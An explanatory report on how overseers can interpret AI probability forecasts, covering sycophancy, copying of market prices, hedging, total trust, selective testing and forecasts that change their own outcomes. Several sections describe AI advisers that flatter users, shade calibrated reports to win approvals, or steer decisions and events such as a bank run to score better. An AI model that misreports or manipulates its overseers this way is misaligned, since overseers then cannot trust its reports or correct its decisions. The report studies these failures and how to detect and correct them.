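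The same error can occur without flattery. A user's opinion is evidence, because the user may know something the model doesn't, so a model that updates correctly should often move towards it. When that user is the overseer, the model's report partly reflects the overseer's own view, which is not new information to the overseer.

*BASIL* tries to separate these two reasons for moving. It asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a statement that a third party with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and with that name replaced by "I". By the study's reasoning, it shouldn't matter whose opinion it was if the models were responding only to the information in it. The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

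All six models in the main comparison moved further towards the user's opinion than towards a third party's. The extra shift in log odds ranged from 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.163 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A model that would otherwise state 50% would state 52% with the smallest extra shift and 76% with the largest. GPT-4o mini's extra shift was small, at 0.075, but it moved by 0.323 towards the third party's opinion, so most of its response didn't depend on who held the opinion.

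The comparison is imperfect because a user with a real problem usually knows more about it than a stranger with a common first name, so giving the user's view some extra weight could be reasonable. That could easily explain a shift from 50% to 52%, but it seems unlikely to explain one from 50% to 76%.

Average error is a poor way to detect sycophancy. Telling a model that the user expected an outcome nearly always moved it further from its own Bayesian answer if it had already moved too far towards that outcome, but usually moved it closer if it had not moved far enough. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two effects almost cancelled, so the overall error changed by less than half a point.

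Training can reduce a model's preference for the user's opinion without solving the overseer's problem. *BASIL* retrained the small Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers, and the extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the retrained model still moved a long way when given an opinion, almost regardless of whose it was.

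The simplest precaution is for the overseer to ask for the model's report before giving an opinion. If the model has already heard the opinion, the overseer can use the correction for shared evidence from the inspectors' case. The overseer tells a fresh copy of the model only that opinion, then divides the original model's odds by the fresh copy's odds. In the delivery example, the fresh copy would also state 60%, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the overseer would stay at 70%.

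### Asking for the prior and the evidence separately

An overseer can avoid some of this inference by not asking the model for a final probability. LEAP, the forecasting method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, obtains the prior and the weight of each piece of evidence separately. It uses a neutral default prior if there are no good historical data and the model has no reliable base rate. For a question with several possible answers, the model describes in words how strongly each piece of evidence supports each answer, and a fixed table converts the descriptions into likelihoods. LEAP then combines these with the prior using Bayes' theorem.

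This gives the overseer the separate parts behind a single percentage. Suppose LEAP starts at 10% for a late delivery, assigns a likelihood ratio of 3 to the port strike and 4.5 to a worried email from the supplier, and so reaches 60%. An overseer at 20% who has already taken the strike into account can leave it out and multiply their own odds by 4.5. They end at 53%, the same answer as in the inspectors' case, without working out what the model would have said after hearing about the strike.

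Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with the common design, in which a model reads all the evidence at once. On a subset of their questions, LEAP cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 points to 9 and the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206. With the same prior and about as much computing as LEAP, the common design reached only 15 points and 0.250. In the full test, LEAP made all five models more accurate, by 2 to 8 points, but improved the Brier score for only three.

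Filbry and colleagues doubt that reasoning models still need this kind of scaffolding. In a game of Twenty Questions, models that reasoned freely did as well as models inside a system that restricted them to small, separate judgements. This is a fair argument about accuracy, but an overseer also needs to know which evidence the model used to reach its probability, and a free-form answer doesn't set that evidence out separately.

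LEAP depends heavily on its prior. Without one, its Brier score was 0.281 and its calibration gap was 21 points, both worse than the common design's. When there are no good historical data, the prior can come from a single call to the model, and Filbry and colleagues found that such numbers vary with the wording. The designers also judge how to convert words to likelihoods, but this seems to matter less, since halving or doubling the strength of all the evidence raised the Brier score only to about 0.215.

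Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the items are conditionally independent. LEAP keeps only one item from each source to avoid double counting, which is exactly right only when the others are copies. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source count as one independent report if they are copies, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 3 if they are independent. When the reports were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers worse. LEAP's rule is still better than ignoring the problem, because without it the calibration gap rose from 9 points to 16.

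LEAP has another weakness because it judges each item alone. Suppose one article reports the strike at the port, and an email mentions that the supplier moved its shipments to another port last week. Together, they show that the strike hardly matters. But LEAP would treat the article as evidence of a delay and the email as a routine detail, so it would still raise the probability that the delivery will be late.

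## AI forecasters who have seen the market price

Many AI forecasters read the price on a prediction market, which already summarises most of the other evidence. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a contract that costs 60 cents and pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. An overseer can usually look up the same price, so a forecast from a system that has seen it can be very accurate and still give the overseer almost no new information.

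### Parity with superforecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions, called dataset questions, are generated by a program from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

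*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

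The Institute, which runs the benchmark, describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, though high p-values don't prove equality. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical extrapolation to compare those forecasters with AI systems that answered different questions later, and it expects this method to become less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

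The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Adding more bots lowered the team's score, and all 274 together trailed the professionals by 12 points.

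Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objects that the human baseline was collected once, in July 2024, from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and revise their answers. It also argues that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Finally, it says Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in either of the 2026 tournaments.

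Good Judgment's most important objection for an overseer is that a system might just be copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut 100% and the market gave it a little over 90%. But one such success is weak evidence, because if the market was at 92%, the cut favours the superforecasters over the market by a factor of only 1/0.92, or about 1.09.

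### The score for copying the price

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market. Every forecaster receives the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The published score on market questions is

$$\text{index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B_f-B_m+C}\right)$$

Here *B*<sub>f</sub> is the forecaster's average Brier score, and *B*<sub>m</sub> is the score of the due-date market price on the same questions. *C*, the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who submits the due-date price has *B*<sub>f</sub> equal to *B*<sub>m</sub> and gets 72.3. Copying the older price from the prompt instead makes the Brier score about 0.0076 worse and lowers the result to 70.9.

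| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models answered the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Seeing the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of about 16 points, but the models would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged.

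Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after accounting for the number of tests. Two entries appeared significantly better when tested individually, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), but about two would appear so by luck if 90 entries were exactly as good as the market.

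Dominus gives those two results some weight anyway, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That defence works for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because it was leading the same benchmark.

The analysis found that 442 entries did worse than the market price on the due date, although its headline compares them with the price they were shown, which was ten days older. Copying the older price would also have done worse than the due-date price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than copying the older price would have. The stricter comparison, with the due-date price, is the relevant one for an overseer who can check today's price.

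The results also can't show how any system reached its forecasts. One highly ranked anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. It may have copied the price it was given, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar number through its own research. The comparison of forecasts made with and without the price covers only ForecastBench's baseline models, and nobody has published an equivalent test for the leading systems.

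Half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to improve on the market. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so a system may be more useful on those questions than its overall score suggests.

The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about novel events, and it considers an AI lead on them significant. As Dominus acknowledges, the institute had already disclosed that models do better when they have access to the market price. It told Dominus that the price on the day forecasts are due is the right standard because the competing systems have search tools. Its scoring rule already rewards forecasters for beating the market, so Dominus's main request, that the leaderboard show the score for copying the market price, is modest.

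### An accurate forecast with a likelihood ratio of 1

Suppose a market gives a 60% chance that a port strike will last into next week, and market prices like this one are calibrated. An AI system that copies the price is then calibrated too. An overseer who hasn't seen the market and starts from a base rate of 20% should move to 60% on hearing the AI's forecast, so the forecast has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the overseer already knows the price, the same forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1.

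The mistake matters most for someone who has evidence of their own. Suppose the second overseer also hears from a union contact, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Their probability should now be 82%. The system's 60% is no reason to change it, but averaging the two would lower it to 71%, and treating the system's report as independent evidence from a 50% prior would raise it to 87%.

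If the system had seen the price of 60% and reported 70%, the overseer could divide out the price as in the inspectors' case. The ratio of the odds is 2.33/1.5, or about 1.56, which would move the overseer from 82% to 88% if the system had separate evidence and weighed it correctly. The overseer has to divide by the price the system used. If the system copied a price of 60% ten days ago and the market has since fallen to 40%, an overseer who relies only on the market should stay at 40%.

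A forecast can also add information when it is less accurate than the market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, used 1,610 questions from actively traded markets to test a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system's Brier score of 0.126 was worse than the market's 0.111, but the best weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. With those weights, a price of 20% and a forecast of 60% combine to 33%, which is equivalent to updating the price by a likelihood ratio of about 2.

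The paper uses the weights to measure how much information each source contributed and does not present them as the best way to combine the sources. The test also used past events, so the system's searches could reveal outcomes. The paper estimates that this affected 1.65% of search results, and in a separate test on ForecastBench questions, removing the suspicious responses hardly changed the score.

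ForecastBench's baseline models seem to add much less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, first predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\Delta LL=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P(y_i\mid\text{price, forecast})-\log P(y_i\mid\text{price})\right]$$

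Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the models' average gain in natural-log score over the market price was about 0.001, after correcting for the small gain that even a useless forecast produces by chance. Individual superforecasters averaged about 0.09. If the price gives the actual outcome 60%, a gain of 0.09 raises that to about 66%, while a gain of 0.001 leaves it at about 60%. Newer models did no better than older ones.

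The superforecasters' figure is imprecise because it comes from a single round with 56 market questions. On those same questions, the difference between the two groups was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The models' figure is an average for standard models with fixed prompts. Outside teams' systems, which often do more research, averaged 0.004, but that advantage fell to almost zero without their best round. So the finding doesn't rule out a useful contribution from a system like Cassi's.

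An overseer who wants information beyond the market price can ask for a forecast that doesn't use it. A system with web access can find the price even if the prompt omits it, so Alur and colleagues also blocked the main prediction-market sites in some of their tests. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, their system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The forecast made without the price is less accurate than the one made with it, but its disagreement with the market is easier to interpret. It may still rest on much of the same evidence as the price, since traders and the system read the same news.

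### Pushing hedged forecasts away from 50%

Even a forecast that contains new information may need correcting. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%. The researchers think this probably comes from training on human feedback. When asked whether a swimming record would stand for another month, one model lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks, and the record stood.

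Their system has several agents research a question independently. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The last step is Platt scaling, a statistical correction that raises the forecast's odds to a fixed power:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a},\qquad a=\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$$

For a forecast of 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.02, a probability of 67%. Similarly, 20% becomes 8%, 85% becomes 95%, and 50% doesn't change.

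On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters. Alur and colleagues took the exponent, √3, from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid fitting the correction to their own test. The best exponent for their system on this benchmark would have been 2.27. An exponent of about 1.72 also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, so AI systems aren't the only forecasters that hedge.

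Recalibration adds no information about the event. It turns every 60% into 67%, so an overseer who learns the likelihood ratio from the system's past reports gets the same answer from either number. The correction helps someone who plans to defer to the number or has no record to learn from. It makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse, since a 40% chance of something that then happens becomes 33%.

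Raising odds to a power also can't fix forecasts that are consistently too high, like those in Lu and Zhang's test, because it barely moves a forecast near 50%. A more general version of Platt scaling also multiplies the odds by a constant. For example, a constant of 0.25 turns 50% into 20%. Li and Steyvers used the same equation to describe how people learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence.

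The correction can do harm if the system has copied the market. Suppose the price is a calibrated 60% and the system repeats it, but the developer's correction raises it to 67%. An overseer who divides the corrected odds by the market odds gets a likelihood ratio of 2.02/1.5, or 1.35, and sees evidence where there is none. The overseer needs to know whether the number has already been corrected, and whether the correction's power suits forecasts made with the price or without it.

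### Questions unlike those in the record

A system's record on elections and interest rates may not carry over to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses three, including conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. A record on conditional forecasts also grows slowly, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true.

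A decision usually requires a causal forecast, which estimates what an action would change. An accurate conditional forecast can be badly misleading here. Suppose an overseer asks whether to send a delivery by air, and the system knows about 1,000 similar deliveries:

| | Late by air | Late by sea |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries already in trouble | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Other deliveries | 1 of 20 (5%) | 88 of 880 (10%) |
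| All deliveries | 33 of 100 (33%) | 100 of 900 (11%) |

The accurate conditional forecasts of late delivery are 33% by air and 11% by sea. Air has the higher figure, even though it makes every kind of delivery less likely to be late, because companies mostly pay for it when a delivery is already in trouble. The overseer can correct for this by asking for separate forecasts for deliveries in trouble and for the rest.

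Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on including the right factors. Researchers can't rerun history to check, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

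Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, he writes, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. He doesn't link to the original forecast or give its exact wording.

The first result to fit his description came on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal AI system had proved that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and the proof came with a version that a computer can check. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) dates mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI, to 20 November.

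The answer could still depend on the question's wording. If the question was whether AI would solve a problem, the September proof settled it. If it was whether anyone would receive the prize, the answer for 2026 will be no, because the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a two-year review. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, asked an expert panel a broader question. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes that question as the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, which would also cover the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

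Suppose a rival had given the same event a 30% chance. That is six times the original forecaster's 5%, so the solution should multiply the odds that the rival is the better guide to AI progress by six. An overseer who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now be 86% confident that the rival is. Someone who had thought the original forecaster ten times as likely to be the better guide should still favour that forecaster, by ten to six.

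The miss doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was miscalibrated. A calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts of 5% has a 64% chance of at least one such miss. A list of failed forecasts also leaves out the times the forecaster gave 5% and the event didn't happen. If the rival gave 30% in those cases, each one favours the forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so six of them roughly cancel one miss.

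A pattern of misses is stronger evidence than a single miss, but not as strong as multiplying the likelihood ratios suggests. Five independent misses like this one would favour the rival by a factor of nearly 8,000. If all five happened because AI improved faster than the forecaster expected, they are closer to one miss than to five as evidence. They would still be a good reason to raise that forecaster's next 5% for an AI breakthrough, but not their 5% for an interest-rate cut.

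## A calibrated adviser with a stake in the decision

In the cases so far, a system's numbers could be inflated, hedged or copied, but the system had no stake in the overseer's decision. If an AI adviser, or the company that runs it, gains when the overseer decides a particular way, deference can go wrong even if every number is calibrated. The conditions under which deference is safe help explain how.

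### Total trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that requiring people to adopt every probability an expert reports is too demanding, because good experts can doubt their own expertise. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that it is the most reliable forecaster available. An overseer who assumes that it is the most reliable is already certain of that claim, so they can't also adopt the system's 80% for it.

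Their alternative is total trust. An overseer totally trusts a system if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

$$E(X\mid \text{system's estimate of }X\ge t)\;\ge\;t$$

In words, if the overseer learns that the system's estimate is at least *t*, the overseer's estimate should also be at least *t*. For a yes-or-no claim, *X* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimates are probabilities. If the overseer trusts the system on only one question, the condition must also hold with "at most" in place of "at least".

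Suppose a system has this record on 100 deliveries:

| System's report | Deliveries | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% |

Of the 40 deliveries that the system gave at least a 60% chance of being late, 30 (75%) were late. The reports also meet the condition for total trust at the other thresholds, so an overseer can totally trust the system about late deliveries. But the overseer shouldn't adopt its reported probabilities as their own, because a report of exactly 60% should take them to 55%.

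Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting an expert is equivalent to preferring, for any decision, to use the expert's probabilities instead of your own. The overseer uses the system's probabilities but keeps their own goals. For example, suppose a backup order gains $43 if the delivery is late and loses $57 if it is on time, so it is worth placing when lateness is more than 57% likely. An overseer who knows only that 33% of deliveries are late never places one. If they use the system's probabilities as stated, they place 40 orders and gain $720. They would gain $760 if they corrected its reports of 60% to 55% and so ordered only after a report of 90%. Total trust therefore means that the system's probabilities are better to use than the overseer's opinion before the report, but the overseer may still be able to improve on them.

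Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the system's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every proper scoring rule. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a more direct proof for all of someone's opinions taken together. A better Brier score alone isn't enough for total trust. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a system reports 90% half the time, and 80% of those claims are true. It reports 40% the rest of the time, and none of those claims are true. Its Brier score is 0.165, which is better than the 0.24 of an overseer who always says 40%. But someone who should act only when a claim is at least 85% likely would act on every report of 90%, when the real chance is 80%, and would do better to ignore the system.

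### Persuasion by selective testing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a 30% probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

The same thing can happen when an overseer decides which AI systems to approve for use. Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the overseer approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. An adviser who wants approvals chooses the safety test. The best choice for the adviser is a test that passes every safe system and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems:

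| Test result | Safe | Unsafe | Adviser's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 0% |

Every report is calibrated, yet the overseer approves 60 systems, 30 of which are unsafe. The overseer would have approved none without a test, and only the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

The adviser can't get more than 60 approvals, because calibrated reports must average 30%. If a share *q* of systems get a report of at least 50%, the average is at least 0.5*q*, so *q* can't exceed 60%.

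The overseer can totally trust these reports, since adopting them is correct, but gains nothing by doing so if the two kinds of error are equally bad. Following the adviser gives the right decision for 70 systems, because the overseer approves the 30 safe ones and rejects the 40 that failed the test. Rejecting every system without hearing the adviser also gives the right decision for 70. Total trust guarantees only that the reports won't make decisions worse on average, and this adviser chose a test that doesn't make them better either.

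The overseer can't do better by updating differently on the 50%, because 50% is the right probability given the test. The simplest remedy is for the overseer to choose a better test themselves. Otherwise, they can change how they respond to the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the prosecutor can benefit because the judge's action isn't a linear function of the judge's belief. If the overseer instead gave each system a trial budget proportional to its probability of being safe, the average budget would be the same whatever test the adviser chose.

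The overseer could also announce that they will approve only systems at least 90% likely to be safe. The adviser could then get at most 33 approvals, about 30 of them for safe systems. But the overseer has to keep to the rule when the adviser reports 60%, even though approving that system would be the better choice at that point.

The adviser can do even better against someone who neglects the base rate. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so an overseer who forgets that only 30% of systems are safe, and starts from 50%, concludes that this one has a 70% chance of being safe. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) models over-reliance on AI advice as this kind of neglect. It proposes an interface in which users state their own probability before the program shows the AI's suggestion and calculates the posterior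 from the AI's error rates. That would correct the overseer's 70% to 50%, which is still enough for approval.

### Cheap talk

The adviser in that example couldn't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the economics of advice. In models of verifiable disclosure, advisers can withhold information but can't lie, while in models of cheap talk, advisers lose nothing by lying and nobody can verify what they say. Real advice often falls between the two.

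If the adviser could misreport test results freely, it would report a pass for every system. An overseer who understood this would give a pass a likelihood ratio of 1, stay at 30% and approve nothing. The adviser would therefore lose all 60 approvals.

The adviser's and overseer's interests usually conflict only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser then reveals only which range the truth falls in. Suppose the risk of a late delivery is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The adviser knows the exact risk and wants the overseer to act as if it were 10 points higher. The overseer can't correct for this by subtracting 10 points, because an adviser who expected that would add 20.

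The adviser can credibly communicate only whether the risk is below or above 30%. The overseer then acts on the midpoint of the reported range, 15% or 65%. If the risk is exactly 30%, the adviser wants the overseer to act on 40%, which is 25 points from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 30% and "high" when it is above. With a bias of one point, the adviser could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, it could communicate nothing. In the limiting cases, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, and no useful communication is possible when they are directly opposed.

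These results assume that the adviser anticipates the overseer's response. If training has left a system's probabilities ten points too high, the system won't add another ten when the overseer starts subtracting, so the overseer can correct the error using its track record alone. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, observes that research on supra-Bayesian updating treats the expert as "a non-strategic mechanism generating data". Game-theoretic models drop that assumption but require both parties to agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state of the world. An overseer often can't be sure whether an AI adviser is strategic.

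Valsecchi surveys several remedies. Consulting two advisers with opposite biases always helps in one model, though it never reveals everything. When a decision-maker consults an adviser repeatedly and checks the truth each time, even a hostile adviser has a reason to build a reputation for honesty. But friendly and hostile advisers could then have the same record on routine cases, so a good record is weaker evidence about the rare case in which the adviser has much to gain.

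An overseer who only partly trusts the adviser can include that doubt in the likelihoods. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study people who think a signal may not come from the stated source. With trust *τ*, the probability of a signal in each state is

$$\tau\times P(\text{signal}\mid\text{stated source})+(1-\tau)\times P(\text{signal}\mid\text{other source})$$

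Suppose the overseer is 90% confident that the reported result comes from the adviser's stated test, and thinks the adviser would otherwise have reported a pass whether or not the system was safe. A safe system still passes with certainty, but an unsafe one now passes with probability 0.9 × 3/7 + 0.1, or about 0.49. After a pass, the overseer puts the probability that the system is safe at 47% and rejects it. This small amount of distrust changes the decision because the adviser designed the test to bring the overseer to exactly 50%.

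Doubt about a source's honesty matters most for reports that an honest source would rarely make. In Noor and Yang's example, a relative asks for money two-thirds of the time when in need and one-third of the time otherwise. A work acquaintance asks 0.02% of the time when in need and 0.01% otherwise. Both requests have a likelihood ratio of 2. If there is a 1% chance that the messages come from a scammer who always asks for money, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the relative but to 1.01 for the acquaintance.

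### Forecasts that change the outcome

An adviser can also have a stake in the outcome because of how its developer scores its forecasts. Suppose a widely read AI system gives the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react, so the true probability becomes

$$q=0.1+0.8p$$

The only self-consistent report is 50%, since that is the only value for which *q* equals *p*. But a system rewarded for a low Brier score would do better with almost any other number:

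| Reported probability | True probability after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Splitting the expected score into two parts shows why:

$$E[\text{Brier score}]=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for a wrong report. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and a forecaster normally can't affect it. Here the system can reduce it from 0.25 to 0.09 by pushing depositors towards panic or calm, while the penalty for being ten percentage points wrong is only 0.01.

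Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is sometimes not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, a report between 0% and 100% is almost never both self-consistent and best-scoring. This can happen even when the forecaster has little influence. If the true probability *q* is 0.7 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the reported probability, the self-consistent report is 87.5%, but the best-scoring report is 100%, which makes the true probability 90%.

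In their example of a bank run, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Their formula implies that a report of 100% would get the best Brier score and make a run about 95% likely. A system that reported 100% to get that score would help cause the run, even though it could have honestly reported 10%.

For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to self-consistent as you like, but the rewards have to vary enormously in size. To keep the error below one point when *q* is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, their rule would make accuracy near 67% almost 800 times as important as accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

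They prefer to change what the system optimises. The system treats the outcome's current probability as fixed and tries to match it, rather than choosing a report for its effect on the outcome. If it starts by reporting 20%, the true probability is 26%, so it reports 26% next, then 31%, and gradually approaches 50%. This leads to honest reports, but nobody chooses which honest report the system settles on. In the example with three self-consistent reports, the system ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

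### Conditional forecasts and the incentive to steer

Another remedy is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast that gives a single probability is therefore wrong. But a pair of forecasts, 0% with distancing and 100% without it, is correct whatever the government does.

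This works only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the response named in the question. That is plausible for a government's policy but harder to arrange for a bank run, because the response that matters is depositors withdrawing their money, which is nearly the run itself.

Conditional forecasts also give the system an incentive to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm with two possible actions. Suppose supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25% chance. If the system reports both honestly, the overseer chooses A and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A, the overseer chooses B and the expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better). Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because the overseer never uses A.

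Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete and to score each relative to the other. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the overseer towards the more predictable supplier, because doing so helps both forecasters equally. Suppose both report 20% for A, and the overseer goes by the most favourable forecast for each supplier. If one forecaster switches to the honest 50%, the overseer chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected score is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, where lower is better. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which two AI systems usually won't.

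Boeken and colleagues propose two other solutions. The first rewards the forecaster partly according to how well the decision turns out for the overseer, which requires the overseer to specify what they value in advance. The second estimates the gap between the forecast *p* and the true probability *q*, leaving out the uncertainty of the outcome. For example, if the same forecast applies to two similar banks with independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages (*p* − *q*)². An overseer who can observe only one bank can't use this method.

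### Whether real systems shade their reports

These incentives can matter even if a system has no plan to influence anyone. Hudson lists several ways a model could come to steer outcomes, such as searching possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or surviving in a market that favours forecasters with good scores. Training on past events doesn't directly reward steering, because those outcomes are already fixed, but a model trained this way might generalise badly once its forecasts can affect outcomes.

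Hudson also ran experiments in a toy environment, where models trained on the competitive score did not learn to steer, even when steering would otherwise have been rewarded. Models that had already learned to steer stopped faster and more completely when trained on the competitive score than when the incentive was just taken away. These results show what a reward can teach a model in a simple setting, but they don't show that any chat model in use today shades its probabilities to get a particular decision.

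The distortions in the earlier cases, such as overconfidence and sycophancy, can make a report misleading even when the model has no aim. An overseer can't tell these distortions from strategic shading from one stated probability alone.

An overseer could test for shading by giving two fresh copies of a system the same evidence and telling only one that a report of at least 50% will lead to approval. If the copy that knows about the threshold regularly reports 55% when the other reports 40%, the stake is affecting the numbers. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the system isn't shading, since it might recognise the test or have a stake that the overseer didn't think to vary.

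### When many overseers defer to one model

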